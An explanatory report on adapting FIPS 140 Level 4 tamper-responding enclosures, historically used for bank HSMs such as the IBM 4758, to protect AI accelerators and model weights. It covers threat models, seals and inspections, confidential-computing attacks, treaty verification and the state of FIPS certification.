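# Tamper-responding enclosures for AI hardware: what FIPS 140 Level 4 designs offer and what it costs to adapt them

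## What a tamper-responding enclosure does

A tamper-responding enclosure is a physical barrier around electronics, with sensors that detect an intrusion and circuits that respond immediately, usually by erasing the cryptographic keys inside. Banks have relied on such enclosures for decades. The device inside is typically a hardware security module (HSM), a small computer that stores keys and uses them within a protected boundary, so even machine-room staff cannot copy them. FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels, and Level 4, the highest, is the usual benchmark for these enclosures.

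More recently, researchers have proposed similar protection for AI accelerators. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a data-center GPU, together with its attached memory. It gives off far more heat than an HSM and exchanges far more data with the devices around it, so the existing designs would have to be adapted.

### One intrusion, from the first cut to the erased key

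The enclosure has four parts. A barrier slows the attacker and hides what is beneath it. Sensors monitor the barrier and the conditions around it. A tamper controller, a small circuit that never loses power, reads the sensors and triggers the response. The fourth part is the secret, stored in memory that the controller can wipe quickly.

The best-documented example is the IBM 4758, a card that plugs into a server. *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes its defences in enough detail to follow an attack through them. Suppose a thief pulls the card out of its server and takes it to a workshop. The card no longer draws power from the server, but a battery still powers the sensors, the controller and the key memory, so tamper detection is already running before the thief starts to open the card.

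A thief cutting into IBM's package can get through a grounded metal shield and into the potting, a solid material in which the whole package is embedded, before any alarm goes off. The potting slows the thief and hides the next layer, a tamper mesh made of several flexible sheets with a dense pattern of conductive tracks, which IBM folded around the electronics like wrapping paper. The tracks contain no metal and closely resemble the potting in appearance and chemistry, so they are hard to find, and almost any method that removes the potting damages them too. The card's wiring leaves through a thin flat cable between the folds, because an ordinary connector would have left a hole. Any place where power, data or coolant passes through the wall is called a feedthrough, and each one is a possible way in.

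When the tool breaks a track, shorts it to its neighbour or the sheet below, or changes its resistance, the controller detects the change. Without involving the card's main processor, it connects the power pin of the key memory to ground, which drains the memory at once (engineers call this a crowbar). At the same moment it electrically isolates the memory's data, address and control lines, because current leaking in through them could preserve the contents. The rest of the card goes into reset and stays there. Overwriting the keys with zeros would require a working processor and a reliable power supply, and a designer can count on neither while someone is drilling into the card. Deliberate erasure by any method is called zeroization.

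The thief's tampering erases little data. The battery-backed memory in the follow-on Model 2 held 32 kilobytes, according to IBM's (2000) security policy for it (a security policy is the public document in which a vendor states what a certified module is and what it protects). That memory included the private key with which the card proved its identity. Larger files could sit in ordinary flash memory, or even on the server's disk, as long as they stayed encrypted under a key in the small memory, because erasing that key left the thief with only ciphertext.

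A better-prepared thief would try to prevent the erasure before cutting into the enclosure. Below about −20 °C, this type of memory keeps its contents for several seconds after losing power, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen it keeps them for minutes, according to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. Ionizing radiation can also fix the contents in place. The 4758 therefore has temperature, radiation and voltage sensors, and it erases the keys if the card is chilled below a set temperature, before any cutting starts. FIPS 140 uses the term environmental failure protection (EFP) for circuits that shut a module down or erase its keys when temperature or voltage leaves the permitted range. The 4758 treats a voltage above the upper limit as an attack, but a drop in voltage only resets the processor, because that happens every time someone switches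 the server off.

The drawback is false alarms, because cold can trigger the tamper response. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, and modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay arrived dead. Smith and Weingart designed a procedure for reviving an erased card, but IBM's support team decided not to offer it, so erased cards stay dead. Nobody could reliably distinguish a card that had only got cold from one that an attacker had opened, altered and put back together. A bank can write off the occasional card, but losing accelerators under the same rule would be a much more serious loss.

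Some designs don't need a battery. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss walls that contain a physical unclonable function (PUF), a structure whose random manufacturing variations are the source of the key. Whenever the device needs the key, it measures the wall and derives the key again. Cutting the wall changes the measurement, so the device can no longer derive the key. Deriving the key might take seconds, while active sensing responds in something closer to milliseconds, so a PUF alone may be too slow against some attacks.

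### Seals, safes and HSMs

People often use "tamper-proof" for several kinds of protection that work differently. Weingart's *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000) sorts them using everyday comparisons that still work well.

A seal is tamper-evident, which means it leaves a visible or measurable trace of an intrusion but does nothing to stop one. Weingart's examples include holographic tape and paint that bleeds a second colour when scratched. Such a seal is useful only if someone inspects it. Counterfeiters had already copied holographic seals when Weingart wrote.

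A safe is tamper-resistant, which means it makes a break-in slow and laborious. One cash machine that Weingart describes had an inch of mild steel around a cash box whose own walls were an inch thick. But a safe alone can't raise an alarm, and if the break-in is neat enough, the owner may never find out.

An HSM like the 4758 is tamper-responding, meaning that it destroys the information it protects when it detects tampering. This is practical because the owner can keep another copy of a key elsewhere and load it into a new device.

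Real products combine these approaches. The 4758's potting resists tampering and its mesh responds to it, and each makes the other harder to defeat. Smith and Weingart did not want to rely on tamper evidence alone. They feared that a skilled attacker could reassemble a card well enough to fool trained analysts, and they pointed out that the person best placed to check the card may be the one who opened it. The second concern matters less where outside inspectors have access. Petrie and Aarne accept tamper-evident enclosures for checking how accelerators have been used, arguing that tampering with a large share of a data center would be hard to hide. Such enclosures would probably also be quicker to build because they need no battery or self-destruct mechanism.

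### From bank PINs to Level 4

By the Second World War, some military cipher machines carried thermite charges that destroyed them if the wrong person opened the case. Commercial development began in the 1970s, when Mikhail Atalla thought of using a sealed module to manage bank customers' PINs, out of reach of the bank's own insiders. *Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) calls the IBM 3848 the first commercial hardware security module (HSM). It was a steel cabinet with switches that erased the keys whenever someone opened it.

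Lid switches were vulnerable to maintenance engineers, who had a good reason to open the cabinet and could disable a sensor on one visit and collect the keys on the next. Manufacturers responded by moving batteries and other serviceable parts outside the protected core and potting the core in epoxy, but a patient person with a knife can scrape epoxy away. In the mid-1980s, IBM's µABYSS prototype added loops of fine nichrome wire inside the epoxy. The later IBM 4758 instead used a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors.

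IBM introduced the 4758 in August 1997. In November 1998 it became the first module validated at Level 4 of FIPS 140-1, the version of the standard then in force. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) describes the validation process. The testing laboratory could try almost any physical attack it could think of, and the hardest hardware question was how large a hole an attacker might make without triggering the alarm. A requirement to detect any hole at all could not be tested, so IBM, the laboratory and the US standards agency negotiated a specification based on the best drilling and cutting methods of the day. The paperwork ran to nearly 1,000 pages. IBM's later Level 4 modules descend from the 4758.

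### Inside an AI server

An AI data center contains thousands of copies of one basic unit. At the center of each is the accelerator's processor, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. The HBM holds intermediate results and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. On Nvidia's H100, an accelerator that is now several years old, data moves between the processor and memory at about 3 terabytes per second.

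Petrie and Aarne describe how these units fit together in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled system of 72 accelerators. Each circuit board carries two accelerators, a general-purpose processor and two network cards. Two boards make up a tray, and a rack holds 18 of these trays. Separate trays hold the switches for NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between accelerators, which lets every accelerator exchange data with every other. On the H100, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second. The network cards connect the rack to other racks through optical cables, a second network leads to storage and the internet, and a small management controller on a third network monitors the hardware. Training runs can span many racks, and Meta used 16,000 H100s for its largest Llama 3 model.

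A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Older data centers cool chips by blowing air across them, but the NVL72 packs its chips too tightly for that, so it pipes liquid directly to each one.

An accelerator is therefore hard to enclose. The 4758 needed only a flat cable between the folds of its mesh, while an accelerator needs coolant, heavy power and several very fast data links. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) name three differences from cryptographic cards that a designer would have to address: more heat, more extensive or more delicate connections, and operating temperatures high enough to disrupt the calibration of the tamper sensors.

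What an attacker could read depends on where the data are. Operators can encrypt weights in storage and on the network between servers. Encryption inside the server has been expanding. Nvidia's confidential computing, a set of features that shields a workload from whoever runs the machine, initially covered one accelerator at a time on the H100 and encrypted the connection to the host processor. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus and the whole NVLink fabric across its 72 accelerators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists the lack of support for several accelerators at once as the central limitation, which is out of date for the newest hardware.

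Encrypted links still leave plaintext at each end. An accelerator has to decrypt weights before it can compute with them, so they are unencrypted inside the processor and, on most hardware, very likely in the HBM too. Petrie and Aarne treat HBM encryption as an optional addition and estimate that it would use about 11% of an H100's computing power, compared with about 3% for encrypting NVLink traffic. Keys are exposed in a similar way. Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture to support attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and state that others can check. Whenever a chip uses a key, the key passes through internal wires and registers, where someone with laboratory equipment and direct access to the silicon might read it.

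Model weights can be harder to erase than the secrets in IBM's 4758. IBM could put everything that had to be erased in 32 kilobytes of memory and short that memory to ground. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters. If the weights sit unencrypted in HBM, erasing a key does not remove them, so the controller has to clear the HBM too. HBM is a form of dynamic memory, and *Tamper Resistance* notes that dynamic memory can keep its contents for several seconds after the power goes off.

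### Two reasons to enclose AI hardware

One reason to use an enclosure is secrecy. A developer may want to run its model in a data center that belongs to someone else, perhaps in another country, where whoever holds the machine could attach probes to the memory or the links. (How capable an attacker to plan for, from a dishonest technician to a state, is a separate decision.) To protect the model, the enclosure should erase all data and keys when it detects tampering. Petrie and Aarne add that other parties need to know about the tampering so that they stop trusting the machine. They suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate if the signal stops.

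The other reason is to keep the holder from removing built-in limits or falsifying reports about the accelerator's use. A limit might be a cap on the computation that goes into training one model, or a licence that expires. A report might state that a model stayed under such a cap. Protecting a device against its own holder is an old idea. Anderson and colleagues describe vending machines for prepaid electricity, each with an HSM that counts the credit sold. If the shopkeeper tampers with the counter, the HSM should erase its keys so that the machine can't sell any more credit.

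Erasing the keys works for the vending machine because it is useless without them. An accelerator that loses its signing key can no longer issue credible false reports, but it can still do unrestricted arithmetic, which may be what the attacker wanted. Designers could encrypt the firmware so that the chip cannot start without the key, but then a single leaked copy of the firmware might unlock every captured device. To enforce limits on future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore call for a response that permanently disables the accelerator, for example by burning out parts of the chip.

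*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main design that calls for such an enclosure, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It places one or more accelerators in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor", an openly auditable chip that sits between the accelerator and the outside world. This chip checks and signs claims about what the accelerator has computed, and can also enforce rules. Tampering wipes the secrets on both chips, including the signing key, and optionally disables the accelerator for good.

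## Deciding what the enclosure must stop

Each of the two reasons for enclosing an accelerator leads to a requirement that a laboratory can test. If the goal is secrecy, the enclosure must erase the secrets before an attacker can read them. If the goal is to keep limits in place, the enclosure must make the accelerator unusable before an attacker can remove the limits.

Each requirement is that the enclosure respond before the attacker succeeds, so the specification has to define when the time allowed for that response starts and ends. For secrets, it starts when a tool first enters the barrier and ends when the attacker could read data from the memory or the wiring. Testers would break into sample units with an agreed set of tools and then look for any surviving keys or weights. For limits, testers would try to get the opened unit computing again with their own spare parts and firmware,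 and the enclosure would pass only if the chip stayed useless for training. Both tests should cover units without outside power, because a thief can always disconnect it.

Erasing keys can satisfy the first requirement, as long as the controller also clears any unencrypted weights in HBM. It satisfies the second only if the chip cannot compute without the erased key. Encrypting the firmware meets that condition only until a decrypted copy leaks. Petrie and Aarne also consider encrypting the finely tuned settings the chip runs on, which helps only while the attacker cannot redo the tuning. Testers should therefore start with a decrypted copy of the firmware. If the chip still runs after the key is erased, the enclosure also needs to damage the chip.

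Limits can also be built into the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread through future AI chips, each checking for an up-to-date authorization, so that an attacker has no single point to defeat. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, and a block whose allowance ran out would halt the logic it controls. Blocks this small probably wouldn't have enough room for defences against voltage glitches and power measurements, according to the same paper. The approach also requires a new chip design, so it can't help with existing accelerators.

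### Attackers and their fear of discovery

An insider, such as a technician or a guard, already has a badge and a reason to be near the machines, but may have few tools and little time alone. A criminal group has to break in or steal a device, and can then work on it in private. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, well-resourced groups of this kind could use commercial equipment to infer keys from a chip's power consumption, or disturb its supply voltage to corrupt a licence check.

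A company that wants to escape a rule owns the machines and has all the time it needs. The same paper predicts that companies would mostly look for weak firmware and disguise their workloads, without opening many chips. Petrie and Aarne add that a company would probably confide in only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, but the group could be larger. They point out that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud.

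States can do far more, in part because their laboratories have focused ion beams, which cut and deposit material finely enough to rewire a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne imagine hundreds of specialists working on a covert operation, and thousands if the state no longer cares about secrecy. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

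Electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. An accelerator may stay in service for years, so a designer should assume that a criminal group will eventually have some of the tools that only a state laboratory has today.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes three contexts by how much attackers spend and how much they mind being caught. O'Gara and colleagues repeat its definitions. In a minimally adversarial context, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial context, they spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial context, they spend very heavily and don't care who finds out.

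The distinction matters because a seal deters only an attacker who fears what an inspector will find. A state that has signed a treaty has to cheat covertly, but once it renounces the treaty, it can openly cut open every enclosure in the country. Anyone who specifies an enclosure to limit future use of the hardware therefore has to plan for open attack, even if relations are good at delivery.

### One device or thousands

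A thief who wants a model's weights may need to defeat only one enclosure, once, whereas someone who wants to train a forbidden model needs thousands of accelerators that keep working together for weeks. Petrie and Aarne report that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s over 56 days, and that Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on hardware nobody had tampered with. Accelerators that an attacker had cut open and repaired would presumably fail more often.

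A larger enclosure may be easier to build, but an attacker who defeats it gets more accelerators. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory has ten workbenches and needs a week at one of them to defeat an enclosure. Freeing 2,048 individually enclosed accelerators would take it about four years. If each enclosure instead held a rack of 72 accelerators and took no longer to open, the laboratory would face only 29 enclosures and finish in three weeks.

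The week per enclosure would not stay constant either. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could set up a systematic process for exploiting a hardware flaw once it found one. How far that process scaled would depend on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and money each unit took. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* more confidently calls it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. The two views are compatible if the flaw lies in the enclosure, because disabling a sensor through a known weak spot might take minutes, while rewiring silicon with an ion beam remains slow.

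The two cases call for different measures of strength. Against theft of weights, the designer has to ask whether the best attacker could succeed even once, perhaps after practising on other units. Against illicit training, the designer has to estimate how much money and time an attacker would need per working accelerator. Protection against illicit training also requires each device to have its own keys, because an attacker who extracted a shared secret from one device could open the rest.

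### Seals, inspectors and cameras

A tamper-responding enclosure is expensive to develop, so it makes sense to ask first whether something simpler would do. Petrie and Aarne suggest using seals and round-the-clock video, as is done to monitor nuclear material, and note that data centers typically have the cameras already. Some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but large-scale tampering would still be hard to hide.

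If a fraction *f* of the accelerators have been opened, and an inspector who examines an opened one notices with probability *d*, then the probability of catching at least one by checking *n* accelerators at random is about 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. If the operator of a site has opened 500 of its 10,000 accelerators, an inspector who checks 60 and never misses a broken seal has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was opened. An inspector who misses half of the broken seals still has a 78% chance. But if the operator has opened only one accelerator to steal its contents, checking 60 gives at most a 0.6% chance of finding it.

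The calculation assumes that the inspector can choose from all the accelerators, but Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator might report a few tampered units as lost. Inspectors therefore need an inventory, a rule for missing devices and repeat inspections. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Even perfect seals would not have prevented this, because the chips were still in the data center on the day of the inspection.

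### Guarded and shielded rooms

If the owner of the secrets also controls the building, the building can provide much of the protection. Thiergart and colleagues base their March 2026 draft on US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and everyone enters through a double-door vestibule that admits only authorized people. At least two authorized people must be present at all times, and staff with the highest clearance escort everyone else.

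The sensors cover the room's entry points and detect movement inside. Under the government rules, guards must respond within 5 minutes if secrets are stored in the open, or within 15 minutes if they are in approved containers. An enclosure that resisted cutting for longer than the response time could delay an intruder until the guards arrived. The draft also requires shielded racks for the systems that process the most sensitive models, because equipment leaks information through radio emissions. The shielding must reduce emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

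Even inside such a room, Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection on the accelerators, covering every place where secret data exist unencrypted during computation. They leave the mechanism to each organization's risk assessment and mention zeroization as one possible response. Their only explicit FIPS 140 requirement is Level 3 or higher, for the devices that encrypt traffic between facilities, so a buyer who must comply with the draft has to justify a Level 4 enclosure on other grounds.

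The draft bans collaborative devices such as cameras and microphones from these rooms, so an operator who wants to film the seals would have to determine whether the ban covers security cameras. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to keep out a state's agents, and they leave open whether a company can meaningfully certify its own rooms.

The more basic limitation is that a guarded room protects whoever employs the guards. If a developer places its weights in a foreign data center, or a regulator wants to restrain the data center's owner, the guards work for the potential attacker. The developer or regulator then has to control access to the room independently or rely on protection built into or around the hardware.

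### Confidential computing and its physical limits

Confidential computing is a protection that many buyers already own. The processor creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area meant to keep code and data safe even from someone with full control of the machine's software. This makes it useful against remote intruders and administrators who never touch the hardware. Research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access can defeat it with little equipment.

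Three attacks that year targeted the connection between a server's main processor and its memory. Battering RAM needed less than $50 of equipment and WireTap about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). WireTap mainly broke confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly broke integrity, the assurance that nobody has altered the data. Both worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to DDR5, and therefore to the newest protections from Intel and AMD, SecurityWeek reported. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on those protections.

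In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe attacks using equipment that cost less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. They report extracting the attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted and up to date, which let them sign false attestations. They also ran unprotected GPU workloads while passing Nvidia's attestation check, using an attestation from a different computer. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

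The chip companies do not consider this a flaw they need to fix. Intel said the first two attacks fall outside what its memory encryption is meant to protect against, and its later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), left that position unchanged. AMD's corresponding notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), announces no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Thiergart and colleagues also note that the threat models for commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks.

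None of these attacks read the accelerator's own memory. HBM sits right beside the processor and is probably much harder to reach than a server's removable memory modules. But according to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a TEE in the host processor for both memory isolation and code checking. Enclosing only the accelerator would leave that TEE exposed. The enclosure should also contain the host processor and its memory, or the accelerator should be able to prove its state without the host's help.

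Some operators of affected services have responded by accepting only processors in places they know to be secure. This is sensible, but it makes confidential computing depend on the physical security of the site again.

### Is tamper evidence enough for a treaty?

The case for tamper evidence is that inspectors don't have to make cheating impossible, provided that it leaves traces they can find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model for this approach. A state that wanted a forbidden model would have to open many accelerators, and the sampling calculation shows how quickly inspectors would detect a large operation. CNAS also says tamper evidence may be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible.

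Enclosures that only record tampering also have a political advantage, because states are likely to resist hardware that a foreign power could switch off, and these enclosures give nobody that power. A false alarm also can't destroy an expensive accelerator. Still, developing them may not be quick. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security, including tamper evidence.

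The main argument against relying on tamper evidence is that it arrives after the fact. DeepSeek trained V3 in eight weeks, so if inspectors came twice a year, a state could remove the limits, train a model and have it in use before anyone saw a broken seal. More frequent visits or reliable remote monitoring would shorten the delay. Neither would help once a state had openly left the treaty, because it would still own thousands of working accelerators.

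Intact seals also don't rule out tampering before delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* regards a backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacture as the more serious threat from states, since it could spread through an entire production run. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state that helps to design the enclosure could steer it towards a weakness that only its own laboratories know about. Tamper-responding enclosures have the same problem, so both kinds of enclosure need independent checks on design and production.

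Tamper evidence looks sufficient for a treaty under which inspectors check what accelerators have done, if they can choose units freely and return before a prohibited training run could finish. It is not sufficient for a treaty meant to keep limits in force after one party leaves. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction.

### What the law asks for

The main AI rules contain little about physical tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviewed the EU AI Act, a US executive order that the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, and the UK's voluntary arrangements. It found that all relied on developers' own figures for computing power used, with no independent technical check. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, but it does not specify a particular barrier or tamper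 response.

As introduced in May 2025, the US Chip Security Act would make location verification a condition for exporting advanced AI chips and require exporters to report credible signs of tampering. An exporter could meet both requirements without an enclosure. The bill may have changed since, so anyone designing for export should check the current text.

US export policy could also make an enclosure commercially attractive without making it mandatory. In October 2023, the Commerce Department asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and said that it might exempt such products from some export controls. CNAS recommends building on this by promising chipmakers that new restrictions won't apply to products with specified security features.

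### The least protection that could suffice

The table combines the goal, the attacker and the site. Its entries are engineering judgements based on the evidence in this section, and all of them assume encrypted storage and network links. Where several attackers are plausible, the entry for the strongest one should apply.

| Goal | Attacker | Site | Least protection that could suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
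| Keep weights secret | Remote intruder or administrator without physical access | Any site with trusted physical security | Confidential computing |
| Keep weights secret | Insider or criminal group | The developer's own data center | Confidential computing, a guarded room, a two-person rule and sealed racks |
| Keep weights secret | State | The developer's own data center | A room built to the SL5 draft, with tamper-responding protection on the accelerators |
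| Keep weights secret | The company or state that runs the site | Someone else's data center | A tamper-responding enclosure that erases keys and clears HBM, and that also covers any host processor the accelerator relies on; success against a state is uncertain |
| Verify past use | Company acting covertly | Data center open to random inspection | Seals, an inventory and a protected signing key in each device |
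| Verify past use | State acting covertly | Treaty site with frequent inspections | A tamper-evident enclosure, a protected signing key in each device and independent checks on the supply chain |
| Limit future use | Company that fears discovery | Data center open to random inspection | Licence checks in firmware, seals and legal penalties |
| Limit future use | Smuggler or state acting openly | Site closed to inspectors | A tamper-responding enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator; against a state, it may only raise the cost per device |

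## What a Level 4 certificate covers

Vendors of tamper-responding enclosures usually offer a FIPS 140 Level 4 certificate as evidence that the enclosure works. The certificate shows that a laboratory tested particular versions of one device against published requirements, and that two governments accepted the result. It does not show how much time or money an attacker would need to get in, and for an AI accelerator, it may not even show that the enclosure protects the model's weights.

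### How a device gets its certificate

The vendor first defines the cryptographic boundary. Everything inside it is the module, which is what the certificate covers. The vendor also writes the security policy and hires an independent, accredited laboratory to test the module. The laboratory sends its report to a joint program of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Officials there review it, send back questions and issue the certificate once they are satisfied.

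NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* reports more than 5,000 validated modules so far, over 1,000 of them with active certificates. US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they need encryption, because NIST regards data encrypted by any other module as unprotected. A private AI developer can accept other evidence of a module's security, or require more evidence than validation provides.

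NIST publishes two lists of modules that are awaiting validation. The *IUT List* (2026) covers modules that are still at a laboratory. NIST publishes it as a marketing service for vendors and has no detailed information about the modules on it. When the laboratory submits its report, the module moves to the *Modules In Process List* (2026). A vendor can truthfully call a product on either list "in process", although the validation program has not yet confirmed its security level.

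The signed certificate contains little detail. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) covers 48 modules and refers readers to NIST's website for the rest. Each module's entry there lists the tested versions, the levels and any conditions, and links to the security policy. IBM's (2023) policy for the IBM 4770, a descendant of the 4758, describes the card and its operating rules in 54 pages.

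### The physical requirements, level by level

FIPS 140-2, which NIST published in 2001, divides hardware into three physical types. A single-chip module is one integrated circuit, such as the chip in a smart card. A multi-chip embedded module is a group of chips inside a larger product, such as a card in a server. A multi-chip standalone module has its own complete case. An enclosure around one accelerator card would probably count as embedded, and one around a whole server as standalone.

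The table summarizes the FIPS 140-2 requirements. Each level adds to the one before it.

| Level | All types | Single-chip | Multi-chip embedded | Multi-chip standalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Nothing further | A production-grade enclosure or cover, if there is one | A production-grade enclosure |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering | Opaque, tamper-evident coating or enclosure | Opaque, tamper-evident potting, or an enclosure with seals or pick-resistant locks | Opaque enclosure with seals or pick-resistant locks on doors and covers |
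| 3 | Zeroization when someone opens a maintenance cover or door | Hard, opaque coating, or a strong enclosure | Hard, opaque potting, or a strong enclosure as for standalone modules | Hard, opaque potting, or an enclosure so strong that forcing it would probably wreck the module |
| 4 | EFP, or environmental failure testing (EFT) | Hard, opaque coating that nobody can remove without serious damage to the chip | Envelope that detects tampering and triggers zeroization | Envelope that detects tampering and triggers zeroization |

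In environmental failure testing (EFT), the laboratory takes the module outside its normal temperature and voltage range and checks that its secrets stay safe. A module that passes doesn't need environmental failure protection (EFP) circuits. The HSM vendor Utimaco (2021) lists "EFP and EFT" at Level 4 in its copy of the standard's summary, but FIPS 140-2 accepts either one.

NIST's wording on penetration has barely changed between versions. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, a 2007 NIST draft of FIPS 140-3, states that penetration of a Level 4 enclosure "from any direction has a high probability of being detected" and results in "immediate zeroization of all plaintext CSPs" (critical security parameters, such as keys and passwords). FIPS 140-2 calls for a "very high" probability, and neither text gives a number.

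Under the single-chip requirements, a coating that ruins the chip when someone removes it can satisfy Level 4 without any sensor, battery or erasure circuit. So if a vendor offers a Level 4 security chip to sit beside an accelerator, buyers cannot conclude from the certificate alone that the chip responds to tampering.

### What FIPS 140-3 changed at Level 4

NIST took well over a decade to replace FIPS 140-2. The 2007 draft of the replacement proposed a fifth level. Level 5 modules would have had to block X-rays and similar imaging, protect the tamper circuit itself from being disabled, and resist attacks that read keys from electromagnetic emissions. NIST (2009) returned to four levels in the next draft, but the abandoned Level 5 is still a useful guide to what its drafters thought went beyond Level 4.

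The final version, adopted in 2019, takes most of its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Level 4 now requires EFP circuits, and the choice between EFP and testing has moved down to Level 3. Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, a consultancy's summary, also lists EFP as an addition at Level 4.

ISO/IEC 19790 also requires Level 4 modules to protect against fault injection, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip, for example with a voltage spike or a laser pulse, so that it malfunctions in a way that helps the attacker, such as skipping a password check. The vendor chooses the countermeasures and must document them, so two Level 4 modules may differ widely in how they protect against these attacks.

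Operators of a Level 4 module must now authenticate with more than one factor, such as a password and a smart card. According to atsec (2020), an accredited laboratory, the module must also enforce its login rules itself, whereas vendors could once rely on written procedures. Operators must also replace any default password after the first login. For a data center with thousands of enclosures, the designer will need to let operators authenticate remotely, or someone will have to take a smart card to every server.

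Other changes affect the enclosure less. The 2009 draft dropped the formal mathematical model that Level 4 vendors had to supply. It also added requirements to defend against non-invasive attacks, such as inferring a key from power consumption. But when the program began accepting FIPS 140-3 submissions in 2020, NIST had not approved any metrics for testing those defences, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a Level 4 module has passed such a test.

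### Level 4 modules in December 2026

FIPS 140-2 certificates are no longer active. NIST announced that it would move them to its Historical list after 21 September 2026, which means federal agencies can keep using the modules in existing systems but should not put them in new ones. The entry for the IBM 4769, NIST's *Certificate #4079* (2021), is marked as historical "due to sunsetting". The certificate for the newer IBM 4770 had the same expiry date.

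Historical status does not mean that anyone has found a flaw. NIST's *Validated Modules* distinguishes it from revocation, after which nobody may cite the certificate as proof of compliance. The change to historical status did not make the IBM 4770 any easier to drill into, so a private buyer can still treat the old certificate as evidence about the enclosure. NIST warns, however, that the documents may not reflect its latest guidance.

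As of early December 2026, no HSM appears to hold a FIPS 140-3 certificate at Level 4. On 30 November, the most likely candidates were still on NIST's list of modules awaiting validation. Two IBM 4770 modules, one for each of two firmware packages, were under review, and the laboratory for Utimaco's CSe was answering reviewers' comments. The list doesn't give levels, but the 4770 reached Level 4 under FIPS 140-2, and Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* confirms that the company is seeking Level 4 for the CSe.

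The status of another candidate, the ENFORCER R2 from Private Machines, is less clear. It was awaiting review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *ENFORCER R2* (2025). Neither of NIST's November 2026 lists names it. It may be one of the ten entries that NIST withholds across the two lists, or it may have finished the process or left it.

Level 4 was rare under FIPS 140-2 too. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* lists only two Level 4 certificates, for the IBM 4769 and 4770, among those the company's customers earned between late 2021 and June 2026. A buyer who requires a FIPS 140-3 Level 4 certificate today may therefore find no product that qualifies. Unless the law requires an active certificate, the buyer could accept a FIPS 140-2 Level 4 certificate for now and set a contractual deadline for the FIPS 140-3 one.

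### One version, one boundary

The certificate covers only the hardware and firmware versions listed in its entry. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for one of the IBM 4770's firmware packages, lists ten hardware part numbers and two sets of firmware, and ties each part number to one set. A 4770 with later firmware is not covered until the vendor has the certificate updated, even if the mesh is unchanged.

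Software can also lower the overall level of unchanged hardware, because the lowest level in any area sets the overall one. In Cryptsoft's mirror of NIST's records, a November 2000 entry lists the IBM 4758 running IBM's CP/Q++ software at Level 3 overall, with physical security at Level 4. Another model in the same family, the 4758-023, reached only "Level 3 +EFP/EFT" for physical security, according to Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117*. A buyer who knew only that IBM's 4758 had reached Level 4 could have ordered a model with a weaker enclosure.

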